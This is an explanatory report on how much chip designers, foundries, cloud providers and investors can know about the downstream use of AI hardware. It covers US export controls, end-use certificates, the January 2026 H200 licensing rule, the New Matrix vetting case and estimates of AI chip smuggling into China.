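# What chip makers, cloud providers and investors can know about how AI is used

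## What are upstream AI suppliers, and what do they see in the ordinary course of business?

An upstream AI supplier is a firm that provides an input to artificial intelligence (AI), such as chips, servers, rented computing power, a trained model or capital, but does not run the final application. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another when its inputs materially enable the other's AI activities. A company that rents out computing power is therefore downstream of the firm that designed its chips and upstream of the laboratory that trains a model on them. The paper maps relationships among about 9,700 organisations using more than 13,000 public documents, and cautions that the map omits private deals.

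Few of these organisations deal with the end users of an AI system, and even fewer deal with the people its use affects. What a supplier can find out depends first on its place in the supply chain.

### From chip designer to end user

The supply chain begins with chip designers such as NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI chips, which designs the circuits and writes the software through which programmers use the chips. In November 2026 NVIDIA reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from products for data centres. Its chips are made by a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Server makers then mount the chips on boards with memory, networking and cooling equipment, and sell complete machines or whole racks. Some customers buy directly from the server maker, while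 others buy through a distributor, which resells equipment and sometimes installs it.

The machines go into a data centre, whose operator supplies the building, electricity and cooling. The operator may own the servers or rent floor space to whoever does. A cloud provider rents out use of the machines over a network. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the best known, and they compete with neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral use this computing power to train models, then sell access to them or publish them for download. Application builders put a model inside a product, such as a translation tool, a triage system for a clinic or a camera network that recognises faces. The end user is the person or organisation that uses the product. Investors, such as venture funds and pension funds, can own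 part of a firm at any point in this chain.

Companies often occupy several of these positions at once. NVIDIA's report for the quarter to 26 April 2026 records $18.6 billion of investment in private companies and infrastructure funds, and some of that money went to model developers that may use NVIDIA chips through a cloud. The report also distinguishes direct customers from indirect ones. Direct customers buy from NVIDIA, and three of them provided 54% of its revenue that quarter. Indirect customers buy through direct customers, and NVIDIA can only estimate its revenue from them, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. It also estimates that one unnamed AI company accounted for a "meaningful amount" of revenue by buying cloud services from NVIDIA's customers.

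### Why a sale reveals so little about use

An input is general-purpose when many unrelated activities can use it without alteration. An AI chip carries out enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. A hospital training a model to find tumours on scans, a ministry training one to find forbidden posts and an army training one to find vehicles in drone footage all need these operations, and all three could place an identical order. A radiotherapy machine, by contrast, has roughly one use, so an outsider could learn most of what they would ask from the bill of sale. Cloud storage and language models are about as general as chips, and money is more general than any of them.

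A chip maker can struggle to tell how its products are used, as NVIDIA found when buyers began using its gaming chips some years ago to mine cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum. Mining demand rises and collapses quickly, so the company had a strong commercial reason to measure it. Yet it says in its quarterly report that even mining's past effect on sales is difficult to estimate with any reasonable precision. That statement comes from a list of risks for investors, where a company has reason to stress what it cannot predict, but it concerns NVIDIA's own revenue, which the company has little reason to ignore.

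### Four questions about a product after its sale

The question "Who is using it?" covers four things that a supplier may know separately: who holds the product, where it is, who is running work on it, and for what purpose.

An invoice shows who held a product on the day of sale, but it is weak evidence of who holds it a year later. The product may have been diverted, meaning moved after the sale to a user, place or purpose that the sale did not permit, as when a reseller passes servers to a buyer it never declared. Even on the day of sale, the buyer's name may not be enough to tell whether the sale needs a license. US licensing rules for advanced chips, as NVIDIA's report describes them, also cover buyers whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters in China or certain other countries.

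NVIDIA sorts its revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters. It attributed $12.0 billion to Taiwan in the April quarter on that basis, but notes that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere, so the figure doesn't show how many chips are in Taiwan.

Remote access means using chips over a network without ever possessing them. For example, an engineer in one country can rent a cluster in another and log in. The chip maker's records may then list the correct buyer and address but not mention the engineer. The cloud provider is better placed to identify the user because it can, like a bank, run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which examine a customer's identity, ownership and risk before and during the business relationship. These checks establish who holds the account, but the account holder can still resell access or share the password.

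Purpose is the hardest of the four to establish. One possible source of evidence is telemetry, the data that equipment reports about itself, such as power draw, utilisation and network traffic. Telemetry might show that several thousand chips ran close to full capacity for three weeks while constantly exchanging data, which suggests someone was training a large model. But training a model to read scans could produce the same pattern as training one to read intercepted messages.

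### What the ordinary records contain

The table answers these questions for each type of supplier. It describes what a typical firm's records contain before any investigation. Contracts differ, and some firms will hold more.

| Supplier and its ordinary records | Who holds the product? | Where is it? | Who is running work on it? | For what purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer: orders, invoices, support tickets | The direct buyer; later owners by estimate | Address of first delivery | Unknown, unless a user asks for support | Stray hints in support tickets |
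| Foundry: orders, design files, shipping papers | The design firm that placed the order | Where the finished chips go first | Unknown | Type of chip, which fits many uses |
| Server maker: orders, invoices, repair records | The buyer, sometimes the buyer's client | Delivery or installation site, until someone moves the machine | Unknown | Size of the order hints at scale |
| Distributor: orders, resale invoices | The next buyer | Delivery address | Unknown | Whatever the buyer states |
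| Data centre operator: leases, entry logs, power bills | The tenant | The exact building, while the machine stays there | The tenant, but not the tenant's customers | How hard the machines work |
| Cloud provider: contracts, billing, utilisation logs, support tickets | The provider or its lessor | The provider's own sites | The account holder, perhaps not the people behind the account | Kind and amount of service, without content |
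| Model developer: accounts, billing, request logs | The developer, if it hosts the model; anyone, after a public download | Its own or rented servers; unknown after download | The account holder; unknown after download | Text of requests, within its privacy terms; nothing after download |
| Investor: board papers, accounts | Main customers, in summary | Major sites, as assets | Rarely mentioned | Business plan and the risks that management reports |

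Support tickets are one of the few routine contacts a chip designer has with the people who operate its products. A ticket may contain a serial number, an address or the name of the software that failed. But engineers answer tickets to fix faults, so they may not compare those details with the original order.

At the other extreme, board papers give directors summary information about large customers, lawsuits and regulatory trouble. TSMC's management, for instance, reports to its board each quarter on strategy and other subjects. Shareholders without a board seat rely on the published accounts.

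Cloud providers keep the most detailed records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that would use allocation logs, billing and usage metrics to add up the computing power each customer receives. The total is the chip's peak speed multiplied by its utilisation, the seconds it was active and the number of chips. A customer who rents 1,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and keeps them half busy for 30 days has used about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The provider already has all the numbers needed to calculate this. The total doesn't show what the computing was for, and if a customer splits work among several providers, each provider's total covers only part of it.

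A cloud provider sees much less of what happens inside the machines it rents out. *Hardware-Level QoS Enforcement Features* (2025) contrasts a private cloud, whose operator runs its own company's software and can monitor it however it likes, with a public cloud, whose operator has to treat customers' software as a black box. *CloudFormer* (2025), which presents a system for predicting how fast customers' programs will run, assumes that the provider can see nothing inside a virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. The system still uses 103 measurements collected from the host server, including processor utilisation and unused memory.

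The limits on what cloud providers see are partly legal and contractual. According to *Privacy in Responsible AI* (2025), customers of the three big clouds keep ownership of their data, and the provider acts as a data processor, handling the data on the customer's behalf. Providers also keep only the detail their business needs. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (2026), a survey of 50 providers, found that most customer dashboards break down carbon emissions by type of service, not by workload. When a customer rents a whole physical server, as at the provider Scaleway, the server's energy use is easy to attribute to that customer.

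### Why outsiders want suppliers to know more

Governments want this information mainly because of export controls, laws that aim to keep certain products from certain users, places and military purposes. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Officially approved sales also draw pressure. A House committee said the company had sold at least 879,000 AI chips, with Commerce Department approval, to firms linked to the Chinese military (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*).

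Campaigners, employees and some investors start from human rights standards, chiefly the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means continually identifying, preventing, tracking and reporting harms to people linked to its business, including harms by customers.

Export controls require a seller to know who the buyer is, who owns it and where the goods are going before they ship. Many of these facts are clear-cut, such as whether the buyer's parent company is in a restricted country. The buyer's purpose also matters, especially if it is military, but a seller can often refuse a sale without considering it. NVIDIA warns its shareholders that it could face severe penalties for a violation that "occurred without our knowledge". Where a rule does depend on knowledge, US export law lets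 officials infer it from a seller's deliberate failure to look into the facts.

Human rights standards put purpose and consequences first, and they set no single deadline for assessing them. A supplier should ask about them before the sale, but the harm may begin years later, when a new government takes over a database or a ministry adds face recognition to an old camera contract. The supplier also has to judge how severe and how likely the harm is, and a list of restricted companies can't settle that. Export controls and human rights standards can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same chip. A smuggled server that ends up in a cancer laboratory breaches export controls but may hurt nobody, while officials in a friendly country's interior ministry may use a licensed server to track dissidents without breaking any export rule.

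### Knowing, being able to know, and being unable to know

Both kinds of demand lead to the same dispute over whether a supplier that did not know something could have known it. A supplier knows what its staff have read or what its systems routinely bring to their notice. It could know what it would learn, with reasonable effort and expense, by searching records it already holds, asking the customer, using a contractual right to inspect or switching on a tool. It cannot know what it has no lawful and practical way to find out.

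Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military in 2025 show what a cloud provider can and cannot see. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. It added that it could not see software on customers' own servers or the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. In August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered by mass surveillance. Microsoft conducted another review. In September, its president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that it had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the services.

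The second review used financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, and opened no customer content. Microsoft could therefore find the storage figures with modest effort, once a newspaper had told it which customer and which use to look for. It had promised its customers not to look at what the files contained, and Smith conceded that the newspaper's sources had information the company could not access because of that promise. This is a real limit, but it results from a choice about privacy, unlike the limit on a software seller whose product runs on a machine it has no connection to.

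A foundry cannot track a finished chip into a data centre, but it holds the design file and can ask who is behind the firm that submitted it. Suppliers still tend to present the limits on what they can know as fixed. TSMC said in its annual report for 2024 that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into downstream use and users. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) noted that this warning came months after chips from TSMC's factories had reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through intermediaries.

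New tools also change what suppliers can know. Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), describes Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA has deployed to help detect smuggling. Huang also testified that, as far as he believed, NVIDIA had supplied no restricted chips to buyers it thought were passing them on to China or would do so. That assurance covers only what NVIDIA believed. Most of the argument about suppliers' responsibility concerns the gap between what they believed and what they could have found out.

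Some facts do not exist at the time of sale, so diligence cannot uncover them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may arise only when components from different firms interact, and so stay hidden until someone uses the finished system. A chip maker that asks a start-up about its plans may get an honest answer that is out of date within a year.

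## What does a signed end-use promise prove?

Sellers of sensitive goods usually learn a buyer's plans by asking for them in writing. An end-use certificate is a buyer's signed statement of who will use a product, where and for what. It proves only that someone signed the statement. The signature has some value because a false statement can be grounds for prosecution or for refusing the next order, but whether a seller can use the certificate to know where the goods will end up depends on who checks it.

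### How a certificate works

End-use certificates come from the arms trade, where the buyer is normally a state. In the certificate, the buyer's defence ministry names the weapons, the quantity and the final user, and promises not to pass the weapons on without the exporting government's consent. The seller attaches the signed certificate to its application for an export license. Officials in the exporting country can ask their embassy whether the signature is genuine, and a few governments later send someone to look for the weapons. If the buyer breaks the promise, the exporting government can refuse further licenses, but it cannot easily punish a foreign ministry.

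In 1999 Ukraine shipped 68 tons of weapons to Burkina Faso, relying on a certificate that named Burkina Faso's defence ministry as the final user. United Nations investigators reported the following year that aircraft had then carried the weapons to Liberia, which was under an arms embargo. A phone call to confirm delivery would not have revealed the diversion, because the weapons did arrive in Burkina Faso first.

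The United States uses a similar document for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these goods under the Export Administration Regulations. The purchaser and the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that finally receives the goods, both sign form BIS-711. They describe their business and state whether they will use the goods themselves, build them into another product or resell them. They also promise to tell the exporter if their plans change. For many sales to China, a statement from the Chinese commerce ministry replaces the form.

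BIS reviews the license application with other departments, including Defense and State. An approved license usually carries conditions, such as a ban on resale. For a breach, the exporter can be fined about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful breach can bring up to 20 years in prison. The buyer is often out of reach of US courts, and the main sanction against it is the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a license to receive US goods. BIS usually refuses these licenses.

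### What the law treats a seller as knowing

Many exports need no license unless the seller knows of a forbidden use or user. The regulations define knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness when a seller consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately remains ignorant.

BIS explains how to apply this standard in guidance attached to the regulations, which lists red flags, or signs in a transaction that oblige the seller to inquire further before shipping. For example, a buyer may have little or no business background, refuse to discuss how it plans to use the product, turn down routine installation and training, or give a freight company's address as the final destination. The goods may also not fit the buyer's business, as in the official example of a small bakery that orders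 several sophisticated lasers. If doubts remain after the seller inquires, it should hold the shipment or take the matter to BIS.

The same guidance tells sellers not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would reach them in the normal course of business. A company self-blinds if it instructs its sales staff to stop customers from mentioning the final user. BIS usually treats such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty.

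In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that adapted the list to advanced chips. It warned sellers about customers that had bought no such chips before October 2022, when the main US controls on China began, and customers whose address or headquarters the seller could not establish. It also warned about data centres that could not show they had the power, cooling and space for the equipment they had ordered. The data-centre test is useful because a warehouse with an ordinary office power connection cannot run thousands of AI chips, whatever its owner has signed. But a well-equipped data centre can still serve a forbidden customer, so BIS also warned that a seller may need a license if it knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train models for Chinese military or intelligence purposes.

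### Does it pay to ask?

Under the guidance, if the information a seller receives contains no red flag and no specific rule requires more, the seller can rely on what the buyer has stated and has no general duty to check it. Asking an extra question is therefore a risk, because the answer may be a red flag. The seller must then investigate, refuse the order or apply for a license, while a competitor that didn't ask can ship the same day.

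The rule against self-blinding only partly closes this gap. It bars a company from cutting off information it already receives, but does not generally oblige it to create new sources. A chip maker that tells its staff to delete customers' addresses from support tickets is plainly self-blinding, but one that never builds software to locate its chips probably isn't. Once it has the software, ignoring the results would be hard to defend, so building it increases what the company can be held responsible for.

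Suppose a seller earns a gross profit of 70% on an illegal sale, and the worst it faces is a fine of twice the sale's value. If *p* is the chance that officials discover the sale and successfully fine the seller, the expected fine is 2*p* times the sale's value, which exceeds the profit only when *p* is above 35%. By this rough calculation, a seller that cared only about money would rather not find out about a bad buyer unless officials discovered and fined more than 35% of such sales.

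Real sellers have more to lose. Managers fear prison, and a large exporter could hardly survive losing its export privileges. BIS also reduces penalties for companies that run serious compliance programmes or report their own violations. Where a sale needed a license because of the product, the destination or the buyer's parent company, BIS can fine the seller without proving that it knew anything was wrong. These pressures probably make a company like NVIDIA ask more than the rule requires. They have less effect on a small reseller that can close and reopen under another name. For that reseller, the wording of the knowledge standard matters less than the chance of being caught, which depends on how often anyone checks.

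### How often officials check, and what the results mean

The State Department has run a monitoring programme called Blue Lantern since 1990 for arms that US companies sell abroad. Embassy staff contact or visit the foreign parties before officials approve a license or after delivery. They complete several hundred cases in a typical year, while the department receives more than 20,000 license applications. In most years, roughly a fifth to a third of completed cases have ended with an "unfavorable" finding.

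The checks do not show that buyers divert a quarter of US arms exports, because officials choose most cases when something already looks odd. Suppose that buyers divert 200 of 10,000 shipments, or 2%. If officials check the 500 most suspicious shipments and these include 100 of the diverted ones, 20% of the checks will come back unfavourable. An unfavourable finding can also mean that the buyer had never heard of the order, could not produce its records or refused to cooperate, none of which proves that the goods were diverted. Checks can also miss diversion, since a visitor who sees the right crates on the day cannot tell whether they will be there next month. Only checks on a random sample could give a rate for all shipments.

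BIS does similar work for dual-use goods such as machine tools and chips. In recent years it has made more than 1,000 end-use checks annually, using about a dozen export control officers posted abroad and agents who travel from the United States. In 2023 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. In China the officers depend on the commerce ministry, which arranges and accompanies their visits. Since October 2022 BIS has had a policy of restricting companies whose government keeps blocking checks, which gives Beijing a reason to allow them. The bureau is growing. It told *The New York Times* that it had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026 and imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026).

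Arms scandals led European governments to adopt post-shipment verification, a check that a delivered product is where the buyer said it would be. Switzerland tightened its rules in 2012 after Swiss hand grenades sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Syria. Germany made its first check in 2017, on rifles in India. Both countries include a right to inspect in the end-use certificate, so the buyer consents before the sale. But each makes only a handful of visits a year, and these cover weapons, which are easier to count than the uses of a computer.

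Another approach is to examine the user thoroughly once, before any sale. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the US government offered to approve individual data centres after reviewing their applications against detailed and verifiable criteria. Approved operators could receive advanced chips without a separate license for each order, but could move them only to another approved site of their own. This ties the promise to a building that officials can examine. The scheme excludes countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

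### The January 2026 rule for chips to China

Chip sales to China again came to depend on promises attached to each license. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales there of the H200, an NVIDIA chip from 2023 that is a generation behind the company's main products. In return, NVIDIA agreed to give the US government 25% of the proceeds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). BIS published the terms in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. It had previously presumed that it would deny license applications for these sales, but it would now consider them case by case if the exporter supplied nine certifications.

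The rule covers chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and exchange data with their memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP measures a chip's computing power by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits each operation handles. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800.

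The table lists the nine certifications. The rule specifies who must supply each one, but the last column is a judgement about who could test it.

| What the exporter must certify or supply | Where the facts come from | Who could verify them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of these chips shipped to US commercial customers for use in the US; performance figures, with reasons for any change | Exporter's own records | BIS, from the company's books; a laboratory, for performance |
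| Enough US supply that exports delay no US order; no foundry capacity diverted from US users | Exporter's order book and production plans | Waiting US customers; the foundry |
| Computing power exported to China and Macau is at most half of that shipped for US use, for the same chip | Exporter's sales records | BIS, using export filings |
| No military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological use or user; no blacklisted party in the deal or with remote access | Exporter confirms, largely on the buyer's word | US agencies, for identities; for use, somebody with access to the data centre's operations |
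| Description of the KYC checks that the ultimate consignee runs to keep out forbidden remote users | Ultimate consignee | An auditor with access to customer accounts |
| List of intended remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela | Ultimate consignee or another party to the deal | An auditor comparing the list with login and billing records |
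| If the consignee rents out computing: it obeys the ban on forbidden users, sends no model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to undisclosed users without BIS approval, and gives forbidden parties no remote access to algorithms trained on the chips | Exporter verifies, through the consignee if necessary | In practice, mainly the consignee |
| Description of the consignee's physical security | Exporter, with details from the consignee | An inspector on site |
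| An independent laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the US | Exporter names the laboratory | The laboratory and BIS |

The strictest independent check applies to the chip itself. The laboratory that tests it must have its headquarters in the United States, hold no stake in any party to the deal and carry out the tests on US territory. The laboratory chooses its own sample from each batch, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. These rules guard against an exporter shipping a chip more powerful than it declared, which an engineer can check by testing the product.

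No equivalent of the laboratory checks the buyer's conduct. The exporter passes on a description of the buyer's KYC checks and a list of names that the buyer wrote. The restriction on model weights is especially hard to police, because a copy of a trained model can leave a data centre over an ordinary network connection without the chip maker or BIS seeing it. BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but sets no timetable for visiting Chinese sites. It expected the rule to add 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application, which is hardly enough for a serious inquiry into one buyer's customers.

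The certifications cover remote access at length. In November 2026 Commerce issued a separate rule to stop Chinese AI firms from renting advanced chips over a network, which the Select Committee on the CCP welcomed in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). Military use also proved contentious. In November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published license application data for NVIDIA and AMD, using powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee highlighted four Chinese companies, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

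That does not show that anybody signed a false certificate. The Pentagon keeps its list under a different law, and a company on it is not automatically a "military end user" under the export regulations. That status depends on whether the company's activities support military uses. An exporter could therefore truthfully certify a sale to a company that the Pentagon associates with the Chinese military. Much of the dispute is about how Washington defines a military company, which better information from NVIDIA would not settle.

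### New Matrix and the empty office

Reporters provided the clearest public test of the vetting. In November 2026, *The New York Times* described a visit to the listed address of New Matrix, a 17-month-old Chinese company that the Commerce Department had cleared to assemble H200 chips into servers. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), The Business Times' reprint of the report, describes a bare shell in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and neither a receptionist nor a manager at the property agency had any record of it.

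Corporate records connected two of New Matrix's main owners with companies linked to Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm that Commerce had put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the *Times* that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. According to Times of AI, the first such case came in September, when the *Times* found an apparently unused office at the address of Maginfra, another approved company, which analysts link to the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

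An empty office does not prove that chips went missing. Companies often register one address and work at another, and New Matrix, which did not reply to the newspaper, may have a factory elsewhere. A prestigious address is also weak evidence of legitimacy: Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials have investigated over suspected chip diversion, has its headquarters in a glass skyscraper above Marina Bay, as Yang (2026) noted in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. The vetting looks poor because the reporters used ordinary methods. They visited a building, read its directory, asked the staff and looked up the owners. A young company with almost no public record, at an address where nobody knows it, shows several of the red flags that BIS lists for exporters.

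New Matrix could still have passed the formal tests. It was not on the Entity List, and its owners' links to Wise Road, a listed firm, did not automatically count against it. In September 2025 Commerce extended the list to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, but that November it suspended the rule for a year. The rule might not have covered New Matrix anyway, because the reported connection is through shared owners, not a stake held by Wise Road. The January certifications also focus on the ultimate consignee. A firm that only assembles servers for someone else may not be the ultimate consignee, in which case nobody had to describe its security or customer checks.

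A BIS spokesman told the *Times* that the bureau carefully reviews every application for national security risks. NVIDIA's spokesman replied that it made no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology, an argument about motive that doesn't show what the company had checked. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that Commerce or NVIDIA was doing enough to make sure buyers kept to the license terms.

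The review may also have been hurried. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Stanciuc relays that two of them also said Kessler had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. If these anonymous sources are right, a license is weaker evidence about a buyer than it appears. A seller can treat government approval as a sign that someone has looked into the customer, but the government relies on information the seller gathered from that customer.

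The *Times* reported that Commerce had cleared roughly two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s. The firms included Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business, each with approval for tens of thousands of chips, though none had yet bought its full quota. Many of the chips have not reached customers, so nobody can yet check whether they are being used as promised. Times of AI, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing held back import approvals. On an earnings call later that month, NVIDIA said it had stopped selling licensed chips from the H200's family to China.

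## How much diversion of AI chips has there been, and what did the sellers know?

Smugglers had probably moved AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Researchers use the H100, a chip NVIDIA launched in 2022, as a unit for adding up chips of different speeds. The smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

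Most estimates of how many AI chips have been diverted start from known cases and add a guess about the rest, because nobody can count chips that their owners are hiding.

### From known cases to a total

Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale AI chip smuggling before October 2023, when the US tightened its export controls. By early 2024, his industry sources were describing large operations that smuggled Nvidia H100 chips.

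The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, made the estimate that later researchers built on. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) models two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies, buy large batches from chip or server makers and re-export some of them. CNAS set a range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and added them up. For 2024 the totals ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS also found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called those data patchy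 and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it totaled public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the figure down for false or exaggerated claims and up for undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market vendors in China by the chips each one sells in a year, and added a share for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

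Here is a rough version of the first calculation. Two cases make up most of the list: servers from Super Micro, an American server maker (141,000 H100-equivalents), and chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company (111,000). The others add up to about 30,000. Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the Megaspeed chips did. The middle of each range gives 106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000, or 192,000. If four-fifths of the allegations hold up, about 154,000 remain. The total then depends on how much of all diversion becomes public: it is about 615,000 if a quarter does, 1.5 million if only a tenth does, and 190,000 if four-fifths does.

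The estimate of diversion depends mostly on the detection rate, and no evidence about chips establishes that rate. Epoch AI relies on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud for its central guess of a quarter. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to uncover than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender also find the earlier shipments.

The list may also count some machines twice. In April 2026 Epoch AI treated Super Micro's buyer and Megaspeed as separate companies. On 8 December prosecutors alleged that defendants in the Super Micro case had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). If those servers contain some of Megaspeed's missing chips, the total is too high.

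Customs data can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have good reason to lie to Malaysian customs but less reason to lie to Chinese officials, since selling these chips is legal in China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because two countries can classify the same goods differently or disagree about where a shipment came from.

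Shipping and procurement records show far less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks using public records, found 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in all. It also found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in about six months. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the amount of diversion.

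Two later figures are higher. In December 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the restricted NVIDIA chips that had ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This figure isn't directly comparable because it includes chips that stay outside China, such as those a Chinese company rents in Malaysia.

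### Billed to Singapore, shipped elsewhere

NVIDIA knows more than outside researchers about what it sold, but this helps little in estimating diversion, because chips are often billed to one country and shipped to another. In fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, the company billed 18% of its revenue, about $23.7 billion, to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. According to its annual report, customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing, while the goods almost always go elsewhere.

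NVIDIA billed nearly a fifth of its sales to Singapore but shipped almost none of those products there, so its invoices don't show where more than $21 billion of products went. Billing through Singapore is legal and ordinary, since many multinationals run their purchasing from there.

NVIDIA also has the shipping addresses, which are more useful, but many of its chips ship first to a server maker's factory. To follow a chip beyond the factory, NVIDIA needs its partners' sales records, and the Megaspeed case raises doubts about how well NVIDIA could add them up.

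### What NVIDIA could see at Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out NVIDIA chips in Malaysian data centres. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. It reportedly bought from NVIDIA both directly and through Aivres, a server maker. Its customers included Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Renting to them was generally legal at the time, though a November 2026 rule has since tightened restrictions on remote access. Some of the machines themselves allegedly went to China, but Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

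Ownership was the earliest thing a seller could have checked. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If the company's ultimate parent were in China, selling it advanced chips would have required a license even for delivery to Malaysia.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). NVIDIA staff later inspected Megaspeed's data centres and met resistance. Huang said they got the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes",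 according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked NVIDIA for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. That month Huang said publicly that he saw no evidence of diversion to China. In June NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police, carried out an end-use check and interviewed its chief executive. Huang testified that NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, had decided to stop sales and told him afterwards. The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) reports that Huang could not say whether NVIDIA had passed its concerns to Commerce at the time.

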